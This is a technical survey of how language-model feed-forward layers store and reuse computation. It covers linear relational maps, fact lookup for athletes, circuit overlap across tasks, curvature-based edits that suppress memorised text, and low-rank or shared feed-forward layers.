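The vector $b$ is the average part of the output that $Ws$ does not explain. The factor $\beta$, which is above 1, corrects for $W$'s tendency to understate changes. LRE stands for linear relational embedding. A map is faithful when its top token matches the model's own.

The map was faithful for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. Inverting it also gave a change to $s$ that made the model give a different answer. A map that only adds a fixed vector to $s$ did worse, so the addition mechanism is not enough over this stretch. For some relations, including companies and their chief executives, the model answered correctly but no linear map was a close approximation. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the wording of a question matters little.

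These maps represent all the computation between the middle of the model and its end, including the attention layers that carry information from the subject's token to the last token. A faithful map therefore does not show that any single feed-forward layer is linear or reuses anything.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) give reason to think that a relation is linear mostly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector, before the map is applied. On OLMo 3 7B, a map for a country's capital matched the model 87.5% of the time, while a map for a person's father matched it 7.5% of the time. To explain the variation, they built a readout that uses no information about the relation. It averages Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries, on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", applies the result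 to a new entity, and records how highly the model's eventual answer ranks. Across 28 relations, this rank correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the fitted maps.

Their rewriting of the formula exposes another weakness. If $f$ is the model's own function and $s_i$ are the example subjects with Jacobians $J_i$, the prediction equals

$$\operatorname{mean}_i\big[f(s_i)\big]+\beta\,\operatorname{mean}_i\big[J_i(s-s_i)\big].$$

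Only the second term depends on the new subject, so a map can score well by giving the same answer for every subject. For people's universities, the score counts only the first token, and the model's own answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people.

To test whether maps for different relations have anything in common, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, first with the original 47 relations and then with 79 chosen to overlap in meaning. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, with a faithfulness (here, agreement with the correct answer) of about 0.65 in any combination. Maps that yield a country formed another such group. Christ and colleagues conclude that a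 map mostly extracts a broad property such as "country" or "gender" and does not encode a specific relation.

They also trained a compact model to generate all 47 maps at once. The maps for GPT-J take 788 million numbers to store separately, but the compact model used fewer than a million and still outperformed maps estimated from Jacobians. Part of that gain must come from training, since the compact model was fitted to the correct answers and each Jacobian map was estimated from only eight examples. On new subjects in the larger collection, the compact model averaged 0.42, a modest gain over the 0.30 from always guessing the most common answer.

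| Study | Part of the model | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Feed-forward outputs in six layers | Move one vector to unrelated prompts | Unmodified model |
| Liu and colleagues | Feed-forward units in all layers | Zero 3,000 units on unseen facts | Random units, ten draws |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Middle layer to final layer, with attention | Apply one map to new subjects | Simpler maps and random guessing |
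| Christ and colleagues | Middle layer to final layer, with attention | Apply each map to other relations | The commonest answer |

### Athletes and their sports

If the answer can already be read from the subject's vector, some earlier layer must have put it there. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind began investigating how in *Fact Finding*, the first in a series of posts. They studied 1,500 athletes whose sport (basketball, baseball or American football) Pythia 2.8B can name. Using ablation, they narrowed the lookup to the third through seventh feed-forward layers, which have about 50,000 neurons in total. The input to these layers is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The reduced model reached 86% accuracy.

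If a player's vector is the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector, a neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The vectors for the two real players add up to the same total as those for the two invented ones. If the neuron's input exceeds its threshold for both real players, its average input over the two invented players does too, so at least one of them must make it fire.

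The simplest explanation was that individual neurons each detect combinations of first name and surname and output all the facts the model has stored about the athlete. The Google DeepMind team tested this in three ways, and it failed each time.

- The layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged the recall of sports.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing single neurons were almost uncorrelated from fact to fact. The exception was the pair of years in which he entered the NBA draft and played in the Olympics.
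- The neurons that write the sport should be the ones that combine the names. To check this, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the parts would predict:

$$E(A,B)-E(\text{not }A,B)-E(A,\text{not }B)+E(\text{not }A,\text{not }B).$$

Here $A$ is the right first name, $B$ is the right surname and $E$ is the average response. The result is 1 for a neuron that fires only when both names are present, 0 for one that adds their effects, and −1 for one that fires for either. For the median athlete, the combining done within the writing neurons accounted for only about 23% of the total effect, and earlier layers accounted for the rest.

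The results fit only a weaker version of the team's other hypothesis, that the first layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, a "hash", and later layers look the code up. Pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport in the early layers, but a simple classifier could predict the sport from the input with 50% accuracy, where chance is 33%, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Names of real athletes also produced larger outputs than invented combinations. The layers did, however, break up the sum of names, as hashing requires.

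One neuron had a recognisable function. It responded more to baseball players than to others, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect came from amplifying an existing signal, and on ordinary text it also fired for unrelated phrases such as "External Links".

The Google DeepMind team concluded that the five layers act as a lookup table with no meaningful intermediate steps. Any neuron can trivially be described as a table (3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on), and they argue that for facts like these no better description exists. Their experiments support the conclusion less strongly than this argument does. The experiments show that the layers compute in stages and that two simple accounts of those stages are wrong, but the layers could still have a structure that nobody thought to test. The team also chose the task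 because it seemed close to pure memorisation, so the result is weak evidence about other work that the same layers do. Feed-forward layers can certainly serve as fact tables, since *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) constructs layers that store chosen key-value pairs without retraining.

### Why facts leave little to reuse

Knowing the sport of 1,499 athletes barely helps predict the sport of the next. If the three sports are equally common and names carry no hint, storing all 1,500 takes about $1500\times\log_2 3\approx 2{,}400$ bits, and no rule can reduce that number. The layers can still write one vector for the hundreds of names that lead to "basketball", but the list of names that should trigger it can't be compressed. For addition, by contrast, a few rotations cover every pair of digits, so the model can work out a sum it has never seen from the ones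 it has.

Grammar lies between the two. The Google DeepMind team uses the example of English plurals, where adding "s" is usually right but a model must memorise exceptions such as "children". They expect shared features for the rule and none for the exceptions. The past-tense vector in GPT-2 Medium complicates this, because it helped irregular verbs about as much as regular ones. It may select a verb's past form, regular or irregular, from forms the model has stored elsewhere.

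Christ and colleagues found the same contrast between facts and arithmetic when they held back whole relations. After training on maps for operations like "plus 6" and "times 9", their compact model produced maps for unseen operations with an average faithfulness of 0.96. Outside arithmetic, it succeeded only on relations so close to a training relation that the two maps were interchangeable. When the researchers gave each relation a random vector instead of a meaningful one, the model could still memorise its training examples, but its performance on unseen pairs fell sharply. These maps again span several layers, and the curvature experiments mentioned in the first section suggest the opposite about arithmetic, which depended on narrowly used weights.

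### Overlap between tasks

A transformation that serves many inputs might also serve many tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for overlap between tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the effect of every part of the model and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the parts, and once with single feed-forward neurons.

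| | Heads and whole layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from zeroing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits were made of coarse parts, zeroing one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as zeroing the unrelated task's own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts. Of these, 14 were feed-forward layers, which is half of the model's feed-forward layers.

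The overlap may be a sign of reuse, with these layers doing general work that every task needs, such as turning tokens into usable representations. Or a whole layer may be too large a unit to show reuse. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and addition uses 100 of them while a science question uses a different 100. Both circuits then contain the layer, and zeroing it ruins both tasks, even though they share no computation.

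The neuron results favour the second reading. Circuits made of neurons hardly overlapped between tasks, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. However, the circuits found depend heavily on the method. Two ways of estimating the parts' effects produced coarse circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 (identical circuits score 1), while one of those methods produced circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

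The low recurrence of neurons within a task may also be partly an artefact of how many neurons are selected. Ten per cent of the neurons is between 23,000 and 35,000 per prompt, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for verb agreement. If a task depends on a few hundred neurons, most of the selected ones are irrelevant to it and change from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani varied the cut-off from 1% to 30% and found that neurons always recurred far less than coarse parts did, but even 1% is more than 2,000 neurons.

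Counting shared neurons can also understate reuse. Different addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fire for different sums, so few would recur across prompts even though the group performs a single function. The transfer test avoids this problem if it treats the whole group as the candidate.

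## Separating widely used weight directions from rarely used ones

The transfer tests in the previous section need a candidate transformation and carefully chosen prompts. A cruder measure could instead rank every part of a weight matrix at once by how much the model's predictions depend on it across a large body of text. Merullo and colleagues built such a ranking from the curvature of the loss in their 2025 paper on memorisation, mentioned in the first section.

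### Loss curvature

Curvature is the second derivative of the prediction loss with respect to the weights. Near the end of training, moving the weights a distance $t$ along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12ht^2$. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and by about 1 if it is 200. Along a flat direction, where $h$ is small, the weights can move a long way with little effect on the loss.

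The full set of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights, or 5.6 trillion entries for a single 768 by 3,072 matrix. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces them with two smaller matrices that together hold about 10 million numbers.

For one token, let $a$ be the activation vector that enters a weight matrix $W$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the rank-one matrix $ga^\top$, the starting point of the short derivation in *Beyond the Matrix Sign* (2026). If we add a small multiple of $uv^\top$ to $W$, the loss changes at the rate $(u\cdot g)(v\cdot a)$. The average square of this rate measures the curvature, provided that the next tokens are drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC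 splits the average in two:

$$\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big]=(u^\top G\,u)(v^\top A\,v),$$

where $G=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$ and $A=\mathbb E[aa^\top]$. The split is valid if the activations and gradients are independent. K-FAC also treats each layer separately, as *AI Engram* (2026) notes. Merullo and colleagues estimated both matrices from about 20 million tokens of training text, and needed no labels because the model supplied the next tokens.

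The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are perpendicular input directions, and the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared activation along $v_j$. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are output directions, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared gradient along $u_i$. Each pair gives a rank-one matrix $u_iv_j^\top$ with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and the weight matrix is a sum over all pairs:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j .$$

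This sum pairs every reading direction with every writing direction, whereas the SVD pairs each reading direction with only one. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, the sum has 2.4 million terms.

A K-FAC term may not correspond to anything the layer does. Suppose half the tokens have activation $v_1$ and gradient $u_1$, and the other half have $v_2$ and $u_2$. The true curvature is $\tfrac12$ for the two pairs that occur together and zero for the other two, but K-FAC estimates $\tfrac14$ for all four.

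### Why memorised text looks flat on average

Merullo and colleagues argue that memorisation occupies the less curved weight directions when curvature is averaged over many examples. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because the model relies on an exact match that a small change to the relevant weights breaks.

Over 1,000 examples, a direction used by a general mechanism might have curvature 1 on every example, so its average is 1. A direction used by a memorised passage might have curvature 100 on its own example and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1, ten times lower. Each memorised passage has its own such direction, and together they form a large set of directions with low average curvature.

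A direction's average curvature is the share of tokens that use it multiplied by its curvature on those tokens, so averaging dilutes the curvature of rarely used directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the individual directions "largely cancel" in the average, but dilution is a better description because the measure averages squares, which cannot cancel.

### Choosing directions in a 2 by 2 matrix

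Merullo and colleagues call $\lambda_i\mu_j$ the curvature mass of a pair. They keep pairs in descending order of mass until these account for a fraction $\rho$ of the total, and set the other coefficients $C_{ij}$ to zero.

Suppose $\lambda=(3,1)$ and $\mu=(2,1)$, and the eigenvectors lie along the axes, so that $C$ is simply $W$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{masses}=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

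The total mass is 12. With $\rho=0.6$, the kept pairs must hold at least 7.2, so the rule keeps the masses 6 and 3 and deletes the bottom row of $W$. With $\rho=0.9$, the threshold is 10.8, so the rule keeps 6, 3 and 2 and deletes only the entry 0.5, which leaves a matrix of rank two. Cutting off singular values always lowers the rank, but this rule can delete terms without lowering it. The edited matrices in the language models kept their full rank.

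The masses depend on the activations and gradients but not on the coefficients, so the rule can discard a direction that holds a large weight. Removing a term raises the loss by roughly $\tfrac12C_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$. At $\rho=0.6$, the rule deletes the entry 3, which raises the loss by roughly 9, and keeps the entry 1, whose removal would raise it by roughly 1.5. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to reproduce the paper's edit of a smaller model, proposes multiplying each mass by $C_{ij}^2$, which would keep the entries 2 and 3 in this example. The project has published its plan but no results.

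### Memorised and ordinary text in OLMo 2

The main experiments used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data are public. Merullo and colleagues collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. They then measured how strongly the activations from memorised and ordinary ("clean") text project onto the eigenvectors of $A$, grouped by curvature.

At the input to the feed-forward layer in layer 22, the bottom half of the eigenvectors responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, on average, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to clean text. The results for the intermediate groups were between these two, in order.

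The singular vectors of the weight matrices showed no such ordering. They separated the two kinds of text in the gate matrix around layer 20 and in the last layer, where the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to memorised text.

These ratios reflect the layer's input more than its weights. The activations entering $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ come from the residual stream, and so do the eigenvectors of $A$. Re-initialising the layer's weights at random would change neither, except possibly the order of the eigenvectors. The comparison with the SVD is therefore between directions taken from the activations and directions taken from the weights.

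The kind of text may also explain part of the difference. The memorised passages shown in the paper include HTML tutorials, website menus, lists of numbers and Bible verses, which probably produce unusual activations whether or not the model has memorised them. A fairer comparison would use unmemorised text of the same kinds.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues then edited the model by applying the rule with $\rho=0.6$ to $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ in layers 23, 24 and 25. They compared this edit with two others, tuned to cost about the same in perplexity:

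- BalancedSubnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2025), learns which individual feed-forward weights to switch off. It raises the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text.
- The SVD edit cuts off the smallest singular values in layer 21, mainly in the gate matrix.

The table shows the share of memorised passages that each model still recited exactly. The training passages are of the same kind as those used to tune the edits, but no method used the historical quotes. A quote counts as recited if the model reproduces its last eight tokens.

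| Model | Edit | Training passages | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| | Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| | Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

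All three edits nearly eliminated recitation of the training passages. BalancedSubnet left most of the quotes intact, but another of the edits suppressed most of them without ever using them, which supports the idea that many memorised passages depend on the same region of the spectrum.

The evidence that curvature is the right way to find that region is weaker. The curvature edit clearly outperforms the SVD edit only in the smaller model. In the larger model, the two differ by about seven quotes out of 512, which is within sampling error.

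Besides reducing recitation, the curvature edit raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, which means that the edited model gives the true next token about 17% less probability, as a geometric average. BalancedSubnet stayed closer to the original model's ranking of likely next tokens (0.97, against 0.91 for the curvature edit, where 1 is identical), but it often answered memorised prompts by repeating one word. The curvature edit produced fluent text. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited 7B model continued almost word for word but placed Privet Drive in London.

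Some of the memorised text remains recoverable. When the researchers shifted where the prompt began, the average length of exact recitation roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 with BalancedSubnet. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain summary of its researchers' paper, calls the edit potentially "heavy-handed". It also says the researchers used a small set of memorised examples to choose the layers and the strength of the edit, so the method is not wholly unsupervised.

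An experiment with image classifiers gives a cleaner test, because the researchers chose what the model had to memorise. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on images, 10% of which had random labels. After the curvature edit, the model gave 3.5% of these images their random label, down from 81.6%, and gave 66.5% their correct label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit removed as much memorisation, but the model then labelled fewer of these images correctly (58.9%), and its accuracy on new images barely improved (67.8%).

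### Arithmetic, facts and logic

The language model's other abilities suffered unevenly. The table shows accuracy for OLMo 2 7B on a selection of benchmarks.

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
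| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |

Merullo and colleagues found that the share of original accuracy kept varied by type of task. Logical reasoning kept 95% to 106%, questions with a supplied text 93% to 99%, questions from memory 74% to 86%, mathematics 66% to 74%, and recitation 3% to 16%. The gains on logic were small, with the improvement on Boolean expressions amounting to 12 questions out of 250. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.4% on one of the reasoning tasks, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start.

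In one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but added it up to 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

Among factual relations, accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city changed by only a few points. Merullo and colleagues attribute the larger losses to facts appearing less often in training data. However, they ordered the relations by how readily a linear structure for them formed in an earlier OLMo model, which only roughly tracks frequency. Hernandez and colleagues also found no linear map that approximated the relation between companies and their chief executives well.

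The activations on the edited layers fit the pattern. Those from simple sums and trivia questions lay closer to the flat end of the spectrum than those from clean text, while those from logic problems did not. This does not show why arithmetic needs flat directions. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised sums as individual facts or computes them with precise machinery that little other text uses.

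Other work partly supports the second possibility. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises findings that a sparse set of neurons handles arithmetic through many specialised rules, and that removing them ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities intact. Such neurons would be used heavily for arithmetic and inactive on most text. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also fit this description.

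Arithmetic may also simply be easy to damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed whole layers from Qwen and Llama models, without using curvature to choose them, and found frequent failures on elementary sums. BalancedSubnet is a counterexample, because it raised perplexity by about as much as the curvature edit but harmed arithmetic far less. However, its training protected ordinary text, and much of the damage it did fell on the memorised prompts.

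### From "curved" to "reused"

High average curvature doesn't establish reuse, because it can come from many inputs that each depend slightly on a direction or from a few that depend on it heavily. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, separate these cases with a participation ratio. Let $c_i$ be the curvature of a direction on example $i$ alone. Then

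$$\Psi=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

is roughly the fraction of the $n$ examples that contribute to the direction's curvature. Some invented directions show how the two measures can disagree:

| Direction | Share of tokens using it | Curvature on those tokens | Average curvature | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mechanism | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare but critical | 0.4% | 500 | 2 | 0.004 |
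| Addition, in ordinary text | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Addition, in text that is half sums | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

The rare direction has twice the average curvature of the general mechanism, although 250 times fewer tokens use it. The two rows for addition describe the same direction. The rule would probably delete it if $A$ and $G$ were computed from ordinary text and keep it if they were computed from text with many sums.

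Some editing methods use this dependence on the sample. *CurvDelta* (2026) estimates curvature on a dataset chosen to represent what an edit must preserve, then changes the weights only in directions that are flat on that dataset. *CrispEdit* (2026) also edits along low-curvature directions. To test for reuse, one could compute $A$ and $G$ from arithmetic text alone. If a few directions accounted for most of the curvature across varied sums, with a high participation ratio, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism for arithmetic.

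A direction can have high curvature and a high participation ratio even if the layer has learned no transformation along it. The curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$ measures how much the loss would respond to a weight change along $u_iv_j^\top$, but the weight matrix's coefficient there may be near zero. A large $\mu_j$ can also come entirely from earlier layers that write strongly along $v_j$. To show that the layer applies a transformation to many inputs, a researcher would have to remove the weight matrix's component along $u_iv_j^\top$ and measure the effect on each input separately.

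### What random directions would do

Merullo and colleagues don't report a baseline edit that removes randomly chosen directions, and the obvious version of one would be too easy to beat. In the 2 by 2 example, rotating both sets of axes by 45 degrees gives each output direction an average squared gradient of 2 and each input direction an average squared activation of 1.5. All four pairs then have mass 3, so reaching 60% of the total takes three pairs instead of two.

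The gap would be far wider in a large matrix with an uneven spectrum, where a random 5% of the pairs would hold about 5% of the mass but the top 5% of K-FAC pairs might hold most of it. A random edit that kept the same number of pairs would probably ruin the model, and outperforming that edit would show only that K-FAC finds high-curvature directions, which it does by construction.

A fairer control would remove random directions until perplexity reached the same 22.8, then compare recitation, arithmetic and logic. If arithmetic fell by a third while logic held steady, the differences between abilities would reflect how much damage each can tolerate. The SVD edit has a matching perplexity, but the paper reports no arithmetic or logic scores for it.

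### Tests on small networks

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the projection on networks small enough to compute each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained a small image classifier on 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so most curved directions gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as more directions were kept, and no cut-off separated them.

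The participation ratios for this classifier fell about tenfold from the most curved directions to the flattest, which supports the averaging argument. The photographs dominated the most curved directions, and the noise images dominated the flattest.

The argument fit the results less well when the researchers instead gave wrong labels to 10% of the photographs. These images contributed in the same proportion to curved and flat directions, although under the argument they should concentrate in the flat ones. Keeping the top directions of the first layer still somewhat weakened the model's recall of the wrong labels, so an edit can reduce memorisation even where the proposed reason doesn't hold.

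The separation also depended on the data used to compute curvature. Near the end of the network, it was clear with correctly labelled images alone and weaker when the wrong labels were included. For the network as a whole, it broke down with the full training data. A language model's training text contains the passages the model has memorised, and nobody can fully remove them before computing curvature.

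Bernstein and colleagues also trained a three-block transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The model first learned to handle new rules and later overfitted to the rules in its training set. Keeping only the top directions of the second feed-forward layer improved its performance on new rules, closing about half the gap to its best point during training. The same edit to any other layer, including attention layers, worsened performance on both old and new rules. This suggests that the memorisation this edit could remove was in a single feed-forward layer. The model has only 32 dimensions, and the researchers caution that the pattern across layers may change in larger models. They ran controls with SVD and random directions on the image classifier, but published the results only as curves.

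In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether curvature can show which rank-one subcomponents belong to the same mechanism, using 20 published parameter decompositions of small networks whose true mechanisms are known. Grouping the subcomponents by how often they were important on the same inputs scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect recovery of the mechanisms and 0 is chance. Grouping them by similarity under K-FAC scored 0.25 on average, although it reached 0.80 on the networks decomposed with VPD.

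Mayner then compared the groupings on the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. The K-FAC groups reproduced the model's predictions less well than the groups based on joint importance. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected joint-importance groups restored 99.9% of the model's preference for "her", and the K-FAC groups restored 0.1%.

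## Compressing feed-forward layers and sharing them between layers

Compressing a trained model resembles the curvature edit in the previous section, since both remove parts of the model and test what still works. Whether the results are evidence about reuse depends on whether the model was retrained. If a layer works almost as well after its trained weights are truncated to a third of their parameters, the computation it already performs may be simple. Training a model with small or shared feed-forward layers from the start produces a different model, which may solve the same task in another way.

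### What a factored matrix saves

A matrix with $M$ rows and $N$ columns holds $MN$ numbers. Writing it as an $M \times r$ matrix times an $r \times N$ matrix takes $(M+N)\,r$ numbers and limits its rank to $r$. A 768 by 3,072 matrix holds 2,359,296 numbers, and its factored form holds 3,840 for each unit of rank.

| Rank | Numbers stored | Share of the original | Sum of squared singular values kept, if the matrix is random |
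|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 737,280 | 31% | 43% |
| 384 | 1,474,560 | 62.5% | 71% |
| 614 | 2,357,760 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 768 | 2,949,120 | 125% | 100% |

Factoring stops saving anything at $r = MN/(M+N)$, which is 614.4 here. In a layer with four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, this rank is always 80% of the number of stream dimensions. The last column follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. If a rank-192 truncation keeps 43% of the sum of a trained matrix's squared singular values, it does no better than it would on a random matrix of the same size.

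Truncation would also ruin a full-rank transformation that a layer reuses for every input, so failure to compress is weak evidence against reuse.

### Truncating trained weights

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses the singular values of the weights to predict the damage from truncation, treating attention and feed-forward weights separately. For one truncation method, the predictions correlated with the measured damage at 0.890 for attention and 0.839 for feed-forward layers. In synthetic tests, aggressive truncation degraded attention 3.8 times faster than feed-forward layers.

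The paper traces the difference to the gate. An error of 1 in a neuron's other reading changes its output by 3 if the gate value is 3, but by only 0.01 if the gate value is 0.01. The damage therefore depends on where the errors fall as well as on their size, and singular values measure only the size. A feed-forward layer can still work after truncation, even if its computation is not low-rank, because many of the errors fall on neurons whose gates are nearly closed.

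*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) truncated only attention weights, but included a control with untrained weights. Truncation had opposite effects on rank collapse in trained and randomly initialised models. In both cases, most of the effect (76% and 83%) came from which subspace the truncation kept, and the rest came mainly from the smaller size of the truncated matrix. The trained result comes from a single layer and a small set of sentences. The same control would suit feed-forward weights.

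### Training small feed-forward layers from the start

Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024), in *Building on Efficient Foundations*, trained language models whose feed-forward matrices had a restricted form from the first step. They tried low-rank factors and BlockShuffle, which uses pairs of block-diagonal matrices with a shuffle in between. A block-diagonal matrix connects each group of inputs to only one group of outputs. The shuffle mixes the groups, and the product can have full rank. At rank equal to half the stream's width, the low-rank version keeps 63% of the feed-forward parameters, as in the second row of the table above.

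| Feed-forward layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,274 million | 12.46 |
| Low-rank, 63% of feed-forward parameters | 985 million | 12.86 |
| BlockShuffle, 63% | 985 million | 12.98 |
| Low-rank, 32% | 744 million | 13.55 |
| BlockShuffle, 32% | 744 million | 13.81 |

The low-rank model with 63% of the parameters gives the true next token about 3% less probability than the ordinary model, as a geometric average. Its feed-forward outputs can vary along at most half of the stream's dimensions, because the rank of $W_{\text{out}}$ is limited to that number. In the measurements described earlier, ordinary trained models need about 95% of the stream's dimensions. A model can evidently learn to use only half, but this does not mean that ordinary models use only half and waste the rest.

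The comparison with BlockShuffle also weakens the idea that feed-forward computation is naturally low-rank. BlockShuffle allows full rank, and it did only slightly worse than the low-rank form with the same number of parameters. Most of the performance loss seems to come from having fewer parameters, however they are arranged.

Part of it also comes from difficulties in training. Factored matrices train less stably, so Wei and colleagues added a temporary ordinary matrix $W$ beside the factors,

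$$o=\alpha\,Wx+(1-\alpha)\,U(Vx),$$

and lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 during training. With the same training compute as the ordinary model, this cut the perplexity gap of the 32% low-rank model from 1.0 to 0.4. The final model has the same form either way, so the original gap overstated what the missing parameters were worth.

Wei and colleagues also made the models wider and gave attention fewer parameters. With equal training compute, a 464-million-parameter model of this kind matched an ordinary one with 729 million (perplexity 14.27 against 14.29). The smaller model was trained on more text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the structure.

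### One feed-forward layer at every depth

*One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) studies translation models that use the same feed-forward layer at several depths. The main model has six encoder layers, which process the English sentence, and six decoder layers, which generate the German translation. A second model is decoder-only, like current language models, and has twelve layers. The paper measures translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation.

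| Model | Feed-forward layers | BLEU | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Twelve separate | 35.6 | 228 million |
| | One, shared by all twelve positions | 34.5 | 136 million |
| | None | 33.5 | 127 million |
| | One, twelve times wider, in the encoder only | 36.5 | 228 million |
| Decoder only | Twelve separate | 35.8 | 202 million |
| | One, shared | 34.4 | 110 million |
| | One, shared and widened | 36.1 | 202 million |

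A single shared layer of ordinary width recovers about half of what the twelve separate layers add, with about a twelfth of their parameters. This may not be strong evidence that the layers do similar work, because the first few feed-forward parameters may help the most. A fairer comparison would be with twelve separate layers of 341 neurons each, which would have about as many parameters as the shared layer.

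The widened shared layer matches or beats the baseline with the same number of parameters, though the 0.3-point gain in the decoder-only model was not statistically significant and the model ran 12% slower. However, a layer with twelve times the neurons could hold all twelve original layers side by side. If the residual stream carries some sign of the current depth, a different group of neurons could switch on at each depth, and the layer would then apply a different transformation at each depth despite using the same parameters. Measuring how much the sets of active neurons overlap between depths would show whether this happens.

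Sharing attention weights instead caused larger losses. This suggests that feed-forward layers are easier to share, at least in translation models of this size.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Extreme Parameter Compression for Pre-trained Language Models*, shared pieces of matrices rather than whole layers. They cut the weights of BERT, an early language model, into square blocks and wrote each block as

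$$W_i\approx U\Big(\sum_k p_{ik}\,C_k\Big)V .$$

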